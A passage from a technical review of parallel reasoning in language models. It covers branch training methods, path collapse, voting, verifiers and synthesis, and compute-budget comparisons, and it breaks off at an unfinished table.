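3. Reinforcement learning continues with branches that really run in parallel. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1.

In the last stage, the software discards malformed attempts, so the reward depends only on the answer. Wu and colleagues also removed a standard limit on how much training can change a token's probability, which had sometimes blocked learning on the markers that open and close branches.

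Parason starts from 964 ThreadWeaver traces. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled their parallel stages as subtasks or trials, and Qwen3-8B wrote additional trials. After learning from these examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning with a reward that also covers length and branching. A wrong answer earns −1, and a right one earns 1 + 2x, where:

x = −α · (length of the longest path) + β · (share of tokens in branches) + a capped bonus for parallel work

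The length and share are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and subtasks and trials have separate values of β. Suppose α and the β for trials are both 0.1. Ignoring the bonus, a right answer earns 1.2 if its longest path is one standard deviation shorter than average and its trial share is average. A right answer also earns 1.2 if its longest path is average and its trial share is one standard deviation above average. The model can therefore earn more by putting more text into trials, whether or not those trials take different approaches.

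### Accuracy and critical path against sequential training

The most direct test of parallel training compares it with sequential training on the same data. Wu and colleagues did this for NPR:

| Benchmark | Original model | Sequential training | Parallel training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 47.4% | 49.2% | 50.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 31.0% | 26.3% | 30.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 64.0% | 62.2% | 63.7% |
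| Minerva Math | 41.2% | 38.2% | 43.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 80.2% | 78.9% | 81.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Math500 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Average | 63.7% | 62.0% | 65.0% |

Parallel training did better than sequential training on all eight benchmarks, by 3.0 points on average. But sequential training had made the original model worse, so the gain over the original was only 1.3 points. The paper's largest improvement, from 39.9% to 64.4%, is for an older version of the model with a much lower starting score. The paper has no sequential comparison for that version, so it is unclear how much the branches contributed.

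Wu and colleagues report that NPR generated 2.9 to 4.6 times as many tokens per second as the sequential model. The count includes every branch, so NPR does not necessarily reach an answer that much sooner. If a model writes four times as fast but produces twice as much text, it finishes only twice as fast. The paper does not give the length of the critical path. While building NPR, the team found that the software they started from counted only the longest branch towards the token limit, so runs could exceed the limit.

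In a direct comparison, ThreadWeaver's critical path was 13% shorter than a sequential model's. Parallel-R1's accuracy advantage is small. In Qian and colleagues' reproduction, its unseen mode averaged 45.4% on four mathematics benchmarks with a single attempt, compared with 44.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Parason's results are harder to compare with sequential training. Zhang and colleagues say they tested sequential models trained from the same base model and data, but their accuracy tables include none. They do report the length of the longest path and an "acceleration ratio", the total number of tokens divided by the longest path. Multiplying the two gives a rough total. These are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Math500:

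| System | Longest path | Acceleration ratio | Approximate total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadWeaver | 13,300 | 1.18 | 15,700 | 77.6% |
| Parason, trained on examples only | 14,100 | 1.27 | 17,900 | 78.3% |
| Parason, trial reward of 0.1, no length penalty | 15,700 | 1.71 | 26,800 | 80.4% |
| Parason, trial reward of 0.025, length penalty of 0.1 | 13,200 | 1.46 | 19,300 | 79.4% |

The trial reward without a length penalty raised the acceleration ratio from 1.27 to 1.71, but it also made the longest path about 11% longer. The ratio rose because the model wrote about 50% more text and put much of it into branches. With the length penalty, the longest path was 6% shorter than after training on examples alone.

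The paper's results only weakly support its conclusion that rewarding trials improves accuracy and rewarding subtasks reduces delay. Without the length penalty, the best average accuracy on four benchmarks was 84.7% with a trial reward and 84.2% with a subtask reward, and every version with either reward had a longer critical path than the model trained only on examples. The length penalty had a clearer effect on delay.

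Running the branches in parallel saves time compared with doing the same kind of work in sequence. On the easiest AIME 2024 problems, the average time fell from 304 to 188 seconds, and on the hardest from 716 to 487 seconds. These speedups of 1.62 and 1.47 times are smaller than the token ratios of 1.70 and 1.73.

### When branches repeat one another

Opening more branches helps little if they all follow the same reasoning, a problem Qian and colleagues call path collapse. They reproduced Parallel-R1 and took 1,156 parallel blocks, each with two complete paths, from its answers to mathematics problems. They used GPT-5-mini to rate how similar the two paths were in approach, structure, technique, style and strategy, and 61.8% of blocks scored at least 0.9 out of 1. In one example, both paths made the same argument about the corners of a shape, in slightly different words, and concluded that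 a probability was 1/8.

The exact percentage depends on the judge, and the researchers caution that the judge's ratings have limits. All the blocks also came from the same point in training, so the percentage alone cannot show that training caused the repetition.

Qian and colleagues argue that training made the paths converge on one approach because the reward depends only on the final answer. If one approach is the most reliable, training makes every path more likely to use it. This is plausible, but they leave out the merge, where the model chooses between the paths' answers. Suppose approach A works on 70% of problems and approach B works on half of the rest. Two paths that both use A, and always succeed or fail together, solve 70% of problems. One path with each approach could solve 85%, if the model reliably picked the right answer. In that case, rewarding only the final answer would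 favour using different approaches. Collapse is more likely when the model is bad at telling which path is right, or when a second approach seldom solves problems the first can't. In the paper's introduction, Qian and colleagues write that the reward inherently drives paths together, but in an appendix they write that their analysis does not establish that collapse is inevitable.

### Planning different routes in advance

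Guo and colleagues try to keep branches from repeating each other by having the model plan them together. The model writes four short outlines in one text, so it can make each one different from those before it. The software then starts four branches, each with the question and one outline.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to do this, alternating between the outlines and the paths. To score the outlines, the model solved the problem several times from each one, and the reward was the share of right answers. For comparison, they trained the same base model to solve problems with independent paths, using a similar set of examples and the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The table shows average results on six mathematics benchmarks with four paths per problem:

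| Measure | Independent paths, before reinforcement learning | Outlined paths, before | Independent paths, after | Outlined paths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path chosen at random | 30.3% | 27.6% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Majority vote | 30.4% | 29.1% | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| At least one path correct | 42.3% | 39.0% | 47.2% | 50.6% |

Outlines lowered accuracy until the model had been trained with them, then raised it, though not on every test. On AIME 2025, majority-vote accuracy was 22.8% with outlines and 24.6% without.

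It is less clear that the gains come from more varied paths. After training, a single path chosen at random was 2.9 points more accurate with outlines, and the chance that at least one of four paths was correct was 3.4 points higher. Most of the gain could therefore come from better individual paths. The reward for outlines also depends only on success, so four copies of one good outline would receive the same reward as four different outlines that worked equally well.

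Over 256 paths, the model with outlines gave an average of 27.6 different answers per problem, compared with 23.5 for independent paths. These totals include wrong answers, so they are direct evidence that the model explored more widely, but not that doing so was useful. Correct paths were also about 15% shorter with outlines.

### Penalizing identical openings

Qian and colleagues instead reward a model when its paths begin differently. A program compares the first n tokens of each pair of paths and scores the pair 1 if they differ and 0 if they are identical. The diversity reward is the average score over all pairs. If two paths begin with "First" and a third with "Let", two of the three pairs differ, so the reward is 0.67.

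In the main experiments, n was 1, so the program looked only at the first token of each path. The researchers gave the reward a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct answer, and applied it in only two of every ten training steps so that the model wouldn't choose strange openings at the expense of right answers. They acknowledge that two paths can start with different words and still use the same method.

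The reward changed the rest of the text too. Qian and colleagues compared the vocabulary of two paths and measured the share of all their distinct words that appeared in only one path. This share rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93 across four mathematics benchmarks. GPT-5-mini also rated the new paths as less similar in approach and strategy, which suggests that the model did more than reword the same solution.

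The effect on accuracy was much smaller. With a single attempt per problem, average accuracy on the four benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 46.4%. The paper highlights a larger gain in pass@16 on AIME 2024, from 37.1% to 43.3%. However, another of its tables gives 40.2% for what appears to be the same model and test, which would halve the gain.

The clearest benefit appeared when the researchers drew many complete solutions:

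| Training method | pass@1 on AIME 2025 | pass@256 on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Parallel-R1 | 18.3% | 50.9% |
| Parallel-R1 with the diversity reward | 18.5% | 57.0% |

Parallel-R1 was more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in 256 attempts. The diversity reward removed that disadvantage and hardly changed the accuracy of a single attempt.

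More variety does not always help. When the researchers rewarded differences in wording across whole paths, the model did worse overall than with no diversity reward. Increasing the number of paths in each block from two to four also lowered single-attempt accuracy on all three benchmarks they tested, including a drop from 64.4% to 61.9% on AMC 2023.

### Parallel reasoning in commercial models

Guo and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both cite Google's Gemini as a prominent commercial example. They link its success at the International Mathematical Olympiad to parallel thinking, which Qian and colleagues say Gemini combined with sequential thinking. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, and neither explains how many branches Gemini opened, whether the branches had access to each other's text or how Gemini merged them.

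Zhang and colleagues' analysis of commercial models relied on summaries and counted steps that could have run in parallel, so it does not show that OpenAI or any other developer actually ran them that way. A summary that lists steps in order could describe a single chain or several branches.

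## How is one answer drawn from many branches?

After several branches finish, the system must turn them into one answer, which can be wrong even if one of the branches found the right one. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 20% chance of being right, ten attempts include at least one right answer in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of cases. The share of problems with at least one right branch is called coverage, and pass@k measures it for k attempts. The system's accuracy equals its coverage only if it picks a right answer whenever it has one.

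Here is how ten attempts might turn out on a problem whose answer is 18:

| Answer | Chance on each attempt | Appearances in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35% | 4 |
| 18 (right) | 20% | 2 |
| 15 | 15% | 2 |
| 9 | 15% | 1 |
| 30 | 15% | 1 |

Two of the branches are right, but a vote returns 12.

### Majority vote

Self-consistency, introduced in 2022, takes a majority vote among independent attempts, using only their final answers and not their reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) rose from 56.5% with one reasoning chain to 74.4% with a vote among 40.

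The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of the total. If the wrong attempts in the example were spread evenly over eight answers, each wrong answer would have a 10% chance, and the right answer, 18, would lead with 20%.

Adding attempts makes a vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a limit for the bad case. If the right answer has probability p, some wrong answer has a higher probability q, and the model makes N attempts, then:

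P(vote returns the right answer) ≤ e^(−N(√q − √p)²)

With p = 0.20 and q = 0.35, this chance is at most 12% for 100 attempts and 2% for 200, although at least one attempt is almost certain to be right. With the eight evenly spread wrong answers, the vote's chance of success is above 99% for 400 attempts, by a matching formula. The model is right on 20% of its attempts in both cases, so the difference comes from how the wrong answers are distributed.

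### Mistakes that branches share

Branches from the same model often fail together. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out what this does to a vote in a simple model. Each branch errs at a rate ε below one half. With probability ρ, a single draw decides the outcome for every branch, so all of them are right or all are wrong. Otherwise, they succeed or fail independently. For an odd number of branches N:

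vote error = ρε + (1 − ρ) · P(more than half of N independent branches are wrong)

The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the error approaches ρε. If ρ is 0.3 and ε is 0.2, that limit is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06:

| Branches | Vote error, no shared failures | Vote error, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 6.1% |
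| Limit | 0% | 6.0% |

When branches share failures, almost all of the benefit comes from the first 11, and adding more cannot bring the error below 6%.

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two branches. But Anchan and Sen caution that a measured correlation does not determine the limit, because branches can share failures in other ways. For the same ρ and ε, their formula allows limits from 0% to about 35%. The limit is highest when each branch fails slightly more than half the time on about 35% of questions and 4% of the time on the rest. A single branch still errs on 20% of questions overall, but a large vote gets all the harder questions wrong and so does worse than a single branch. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts the vote as wrong whenever most branches are wrong, although a real vote can still succeed if the wrong answers differ.

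One reason branches might not differ is path collapse, in which they repeat the same reasoning. Another is that reasoning itself seems to concentrate a model's errors, as Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The study ran two Qwen3 models eight times on each of 1,171 problems, with reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On Math500, turning reasoning on raised this rate from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The rate rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Because each model was tested in both modes, differences in training cannot explain the result.

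The effect on voting was much smaller, because reasoning also made the models err less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Across all eight models, voting among eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors on Math500, both for reasoning models and for the others. When fewer than half of the attempts were right, voting picked the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

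### Using confidence to weight or filter votes

A weighted vote adds up the confidence of the branches that gave each answer, instead of counting the branches. In the opening example, the four branches that answered 12 might have a confidence of 0.4 each, and the two that answered 18 might have 0.9. The weighted vote would then choose 18, by 1.8 to 1.6. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

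Althoubi tested seven weighting methods with eight models on five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. The methods used signals such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the reasoning and the number of words like "maybe". None of the combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

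Some signals had opposite effects with reasoning on and off. In a score that combined six signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer's tokens raised an answer's score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. This may be because the model has already settled on an answer by the end of its chain of thought, so the probability reflects how firmly it has settled rather than whether the answer is right.

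A system can also filter branches, discarding some before the vote, which these experiments did not test. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) filtered by length in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They drew 20 answers per question from each of four reasoning models and compared the answer with the shortest reasoning chain to one picked at random. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, choosing the shortest chain raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 83.3% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 47.7% to 63.4% for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. A vote among the three shortest chains was more accurate than a vote among all the chains for almost every model and number of attempts.

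Hassid and colleagues found that short chains contained fewer backtracks, so they may do well for the same reason as chains with a low failed-step fraction. But length is not always a dependable sign of a right answer. On multiple-choice science questions, choosing DeepSeek-R1's shortest chain gave 75.8%, compared with 76.2% for a random one. Althoubi also found that length separated right from wrong answers much better in open-ended mathematics than in multiple-choice questions.

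### Selection by a verifier

A verifier can score whole solutions or single steps, and either way it can use information that voting does not use. Step scores can expose a bad deduction behind a plausible answer, but a long solution gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and one rejection is enough to discard a solution, it will discard about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

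A system can also combine verification with voting by adding up the scores of all branches that give the same answer. With many attempts, the answer with the highest product of frequency and average score wins. In the opening example, 18 appears 20% of the time and 12 appears 35% of the time. If the verifier gives them average scores of 0.8 and 0.4, 18 wins by 0.16 to 0.14. If the average score for 12 is instead 0.5, its product rises to 0.175 and the system returns the wrong answer.

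Choosing the single highest-scoring branch creates a different problem. The more candidates a system generates, the more likely it is to find one that the verifier badly overrates. To see how strong this effect can be, take a nearly perfect verifier that ranks right answers above wrong ones, except that 1% of wrong answers have a flaw that earns them the top score. If each attempt is right 20% of the time, it has a 0.8% chance of being one of these overrated answers. The system succeeds if it has at least one right answer and no overrated one, which happens with probability 0.992ᴺ − 0.792ᴺ:

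| Candidates (N) | At least one is right | The top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 83% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The search selects for the verifier's errors, so this can happen without anyone attacking the verifier. Real verifiers make many kinds of error, so their accuracy need not fall this sharply. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examined selection among up to 256 candidates, using some verifiers trained on final outcomes and others trained on steps. It attributes the failures of larger searches to verifiers discarding every branch that could still lead to the right answer. An exact checker, such as a calculator for the 24 game, doesn't have this problem.

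Running a verifier several times can help, depending on how the system combines the verdicts. An error in a proof is easy to miss, so most checks may pass a faulty proof. If each check has a 30% chance of finding the error, a majority of five checks will find it only 16% of the time, but at least one will find it 83% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) therefore rejects a proof if any check reports an error. It found that this improved verification, while a majority vote hardly helped.

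But false alarms also add up. If each check wrongly reports an error in 5% of sound proofs, five checks will reject 23% of them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) addresses this by having a second model validate each alleged error separately, with 16 votes per error. The researchers added this step to two existing verifiers, and it worked better than voting on the overall verdict.

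### AgentAuditor: comparing branches where they diverge

Verifiers usually judge each branch separately, although two branches may agree for many steps and differ because of one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that looks for that step. It starts from the traces of several agents, usually three, and works as follows:

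1. A program splits each trace into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings into one node, so that the traces form a tree that forks where the agents diverge.
3. At the first fork, a model called the auditor reads the steps the branches share and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by checking the facts, logic, assumptions and constraints of the problem.
4. The auditor repeats this at later forks until it reaches an answer. The system can also keep several branches in play, in case an early choice was wrong.

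In one example, two of three agents made mistakes working out how many pizzas to order. One added cheese slices to pepperoni slices, although the two kinds of pizza had different numbers of slices, and the other counted an extra guest. The auditor rejected both branches at the point where the agent made the mistake.

The auditor's input includes the number of agents that support each branch, so it might learn to follow the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the branch with more support was sometimes wrong. They compared AgentAuditor with a majority vote and with a judge model that reads the complete traces and picks an answer. All the methods received the same traces, from small Llama and Qwen models released in 2024. The agents had debated the question beforehand in the first four rows of the table and had worked independently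 in the last two.

| Questions | Majority vote | Judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.5% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 19.3% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.9% | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 67.6% | 67.0% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue (facts from several passages) | 29.8% | 30.5% | 34.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.9% | 58.5% | 63.4% |

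AgentAuditor beat the vote by an average of 3.2 points on the first four sets of questions, across four ways of organizing the agents. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge, because it read only the parts near the forks. The gains were much smaller with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, the vote was already right in 92–94% of cases with this model, and AgentAuditor added only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

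The largest difference was on GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65.4% of these cases, while the judge found it in 6.7%. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97.3% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the judge.

On TriviaQA, the judge recovered more correct minority answers than AgentAuditor did, but it also overturned far more correct majority answers. The paper's percentages imply that, over 3,000 questions, the judge corrected about 152 of the majority vote's errors and introduced about 192 new ones, while AgentAuditor corrected about 137 and introduced about 32.

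Part of this advantage comes from training, which the judge did not receive. An untrained version of AgentAuditor scored 32.3% on MuSiQue and 60.9% on TriviaQA, above the judge but below the trained version on both. Comparing branches at the forks seems to help even without training, though the evidence comes from small models that are two years old.

AgentAuditor can only choose among the answers it receives. In 83.1% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76.2% of those on TriviaQA, none of the three agents had the right answer. AgentAuditor corrected none of these 2,327 errors, and no other method of selecting among the agents' answers could have corrected them.

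### Writing a new answer from the branches

A model that reads the branches and writes its own answer could, in principle, go beyond them. Take two failed attempts at the 24 game with 4, 9, 10 and 13:

```
Branch A:  13 − 9 = 4,   4 × 10 = 40,   40 − 4 = 36
Branch B:  10 − 4 = 6,   13 + 9 = 22,   22 + 6 = 28
```

Neither attempt reaches 24, but combining their first steps gives (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. A vote or a verifier could only return one of the two failed attempts, whereas a model that combines their steps could solve the puzzle.

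This kind of merge, called synthesis, goes back at least to LLM-Blender in 2023. According to *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025), LLM-Blender puts the best candidate answers into a model's context and has the model write a better one. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model for this task with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model, AggLM, beat both majority voting and selection by 72-billion-parameter verifiers on four datasets.

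The most informative recent comparison is by Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*. They tested three current open models on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with three runs per question, and gave every merging method about the same budget. The judge picked one branch, while the synthesis method wrote its own answer. Both received the same branches, each condensed to a list of steps. The lists left out most of the abandoned attempts, which also matters for auditing.

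| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| Judge | 37.3% | 53.3% | 74.7% |
| Synthesis | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |

Synthesis beat the vote with all three models but did not clearly beat the judge. Its large lead over the judge with Gemma is misleading, because Gemma often replied in prose when asked to pick a branch, and the program took the first number in the reply as Gemma's choice. With GPT-OSS the two methods were about equal, and with DeepSeek the judge did better. The test had only 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

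Meng and Zhang point out that synthesis can reach an answer that none of the branches held, but they don't report how often it did. Their other figures allow an estimate. They give the share of cases in which each method returned a right answer when its pool of candidates contained one. Dividing a method's accuracy by that share gives the proportion of cases in which the pool contained a right answer. For the judge, the pool is the original branches. For synthesis, it also includes the newly written answer, so the proportion should be higher if synthesis often found something new:

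| Pool contained a right answer | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 37.3 ÷ 45.9, 53.3 ÷ 73.8, 74.7 ÷ 79.5 | 81% | 72% | 94% |
| Synthesis: 60.7 ÷ 74.7, 52.7 ÷ 72.8, 69.3 ÷ 73.8 | 81% | 72% | 94% |

The proportions are the same, which suggests that synthesis rarely, if ever, produced a correct answer that no branch contained. The published averages are rounded, so it may have done so occasionally. The result might differ for AggLM, which was trained to combine partial solutions, or for tasks such as programming, where branches can contain useful parts that are easy to reuse.

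Synthesis also returned an incorrect answer in about a quarter of the cases where its pool contained a correct one. This may be because the model has the incorrect branches in its context while it writes, like the incorrect drafts in *Contextual Drag*.

Meng and Zhang's system, ODSA, combines synthesis with verification to try to avoid such failures. A controlling model starts new attempts, has other calls to the same model compare them and write better answers, and sends the answer it selects to a verifier that tries to refute it. When its pool contained a right answer, ODSA returned one 81–82% of the time, the highest share of any method tested with each of the three models. With GPT-OSS, however, its accuracy was only 50.0%, below both the judge and plain synthesis, because its pool contained a right answer in only about 62% of cases, compared with 72% for theirs.

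## With the same computing budget, is one long line better than many short ones?

One long line of reasoning does better when each step depends on the one before and a short attempt would end before reaching the answer. Many short lines do better when each has a fair chance of success and there is a way to identify one that worked. The result also depends on how "the same budget" is defined.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

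Two systems can have equal budgets in tokens, computation, money or delay, and these are not interchangeable. For each new token, a model does a fixed amount of work plus some extra work for every token already in its context. The last tokens of a long chain therefore cost more than the first. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a chain of T tokens like this:

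operations = layers × (a × T + w × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2)

Here w is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it holds for each token, and a is the fixed work per token in each layer. In one of their small models, w is 512 and a is about 2.2 million. One chain of 4,096 tokens takes as many operations as 11 chains of 512 tokens, although it has only as many tokens as eight of them. At a given length, the difference is smaller in wider models, where the fixed work makes up more of the total.

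Suppose the long chain is right 60% of the time, each short one has an independent 10% chance, and a checker recognizes right answers. Suppose also that the question is 1,000 tokens long and that tokens the model reads cost a fifth as much as tokens it writes:

| Held equal | Short attempts for one long chain | Chance that at least one is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 8 | 57% | Long chain |
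| Arithmetic operations | 11 | 69% | Short attempts |
| Money | 6 | 47% | Long chain |
| Critical path | As many as there are processors | Over 99% with 50 attempts | Short attempts |

A budget set in money allows the fewest short attempts, because each attempt adds another charge for reading the question. Each method's accuracy is the same in every row, so any change in which method does better comes only from how the budget is defined.

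### Problems that a short chain cannot solve

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) construct problems on which it takes exponentially many short chains to match one long one. The model gets a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks of the same shape. It has to say which of two points, t₁ or t₂, is in the same network as a starting point s, so a random guess is right half the time.

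In the simplest version, each network is a single path of L connections. If the model can only look up one point's neighbours at a time, L − 1 lookups always solve the problem, but with (L − 2) ÷ 2 or fewer, its accuracy is exactly 50%. For a path of 20 connections, 19 lookups are therefore enough, while nine do no better than guessing. Taking a vote among a thousand chains of nine lookups doesn't improve accuracy, because none of the chains provides any information about the answer.

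The exponential gap comes from a network with a series of junctions. A short path and a long path lead from each junction to the next, and in the version for the experiments there is also a dead end. The model can't look far enough ahead to tell them apart. A chain with room only for the shortest route must therefore guess right every time. It has three ways to go at the first junction and four at each later one, where the other path from the previous junction leads back. With d junctions, its chance of success is:

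1 ÷ (3 × 4^(d − 1))

With five junctions, a single short attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of finding the route. About 530 attempts would give an even chance of finding it, and each further junction would roughly quadruple that number. A longer chain can take a wrong turn, come back and continue, so its length only has to grow in proportion to the number of junctions.

Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a similar result for voting on networks without dead ends. If the short paths have l connections and the long ones have 2l, the shortest route has l × d connections. A chain with slightly more than 2 × l × d lookups almost always succeeds when d is large. A chain with slightly fewer than 1.5 × l × d lookups is long enough to contain the shortest route, but it does barely better than a guess, and a vote would need exponentially many such chains to be right two-thirds of the time.

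These proofs assume that a chain of thought works like a series of lookups. The junction proof also assumes that the model can look up only points it has already reached. Mirtaheri and colleagues support the assumption with experiments but don't prove it. They also prove a weaker result about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. One chain solves the problem if its length can grow as a fixed power of the network's size. A vote among chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing, even if the number of chains grows similarly. That proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and an unproven conjecture about which problems certain simple circuits can solve.

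The researchers trained small four-layer models on different kinds of worked solutions. On networks of depth five, a model trained on searches that included wrong turns found a valid route every time. A model trained on direct routes found one 11.16% of the time, and a model trained on shortest routes never did. The researchers then cut the first model's chains off at various lengths and let it make more attempts. For any fixed total number of tokens, fewer and longer chains did better.

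Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a smaller network, but this is weaker evidence. The models needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing and spent many of those describing their approach, so a chain that ends at that point may fail because the model has hardly started the search. Mirtaheri and colleagues also write that extra attempts become a better use of computing once chains are long enough, which is hard to reconcile with their fixed-token result for the small model. They do not claim that longer chains do better on other kinds of problem.

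### Why backtracking lost on CountDown and won on Sudoku

Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches on CountDown, a version of the 24 game with any whole number as the target, and on hard Sudokus with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For each puzzle, they trained one small model on records of a search program's work, including its dead ends, and another only on correct solutions. At test time, the first model wrote a single chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The second made many independent attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. When both models used the same amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations, the independent attempts solved more CountDown puzzles and the single chain solved more Sudokus.

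One reason Qin and colleagues give for the loss on CountDown is that the backtracking model learned the search program's faults. The program solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model solved mostly the same ones after a similar number of mistakes. Making the model larger didn't help. The model trained only on correct solutions developed its own approach and needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved.

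The other reason is that the training records spelled out every step, so the backtracking model learned to write down work it could have done internally. When the researchers left one step of the search out of the records, the model solved 124 of 200 puzzles instead of 102, which was roughly level with independent attempts.

Both reasons concern the training records, so they are little evidence against long chains in general. With further reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of CountDown puzzles, more than the program it had learned from. The other model became much better on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar, much as in path collapse, that making more of them hardly helped.

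On Sudoku, the search program solved about 98% of the boards, so its records were a much better guide. Qin and colleagues also point to the number of steps. CountDown takes three moves, while these Sudokus have 50 to 60 cells to fill in. If a model got each move right 90% of the time, it would complete three moves without an error in 73% of attempts, but 55 moves in only 0.3%. Starting over also discards every correct cell, whereas backtracking can keep most of them.

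To test this explanation, the researchers joined two CountDown puzzles into one longer puzzle. This reduced the lead of independent attempts over backtracking, and in some cases backtracking did better. The researchers also filled in ten more cells on the Sudoku boards, which reduced backtracking's lead for the larger of two models but had no clear effect for the smaller one.

The CountDown result depends on having a reliable checker. When a majority vote chose the answer, accuracy was about the same as for a single attempt. Voting is a poor fit for this puzzle because several formulas can be correct, which can split the vote.

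### Giving frontier models millions of tokens

Puzzles and small models make it possible to isolate causes, but they may not reflect how current models behave on practical tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six frontier models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Their developers released them between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten runs at every task, with limits far above the usual ones:

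| Benchmark | Tasks | Token limit per run | Gain over the usual limit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (jobs on a command line) | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 |

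The limits count both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. When a context passed 130,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The first three benchmarks have a persistent environment, in which files and programs stay as the model left them. The other two have no tools.

Models achieved most of the available gain on the software tasks within the usual token limits, partly because those limits were already large. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens helped a great deal, but the gain varied widely between models.

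McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks. One has 71 separate hacking challenges and a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten models tested were still improving at the limit. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and has a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested were still improving at that limit. The oldest and newest had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons, since the oldest had made little progress and the newest had completed most of the steps.

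### What resubmission added

A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the software prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. In five runs per task, the model received only confirmation that its answer was saved. In the other five, it was also told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A run ended early if a judge model rated at least three submissions in a row as equivalent. Runs with grading feedback also ended at the first fully correct answer.

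The table shows how far the success rate rose from the first submission to the highest level reached, and how many submissions it took to achieve 90% of that gain:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
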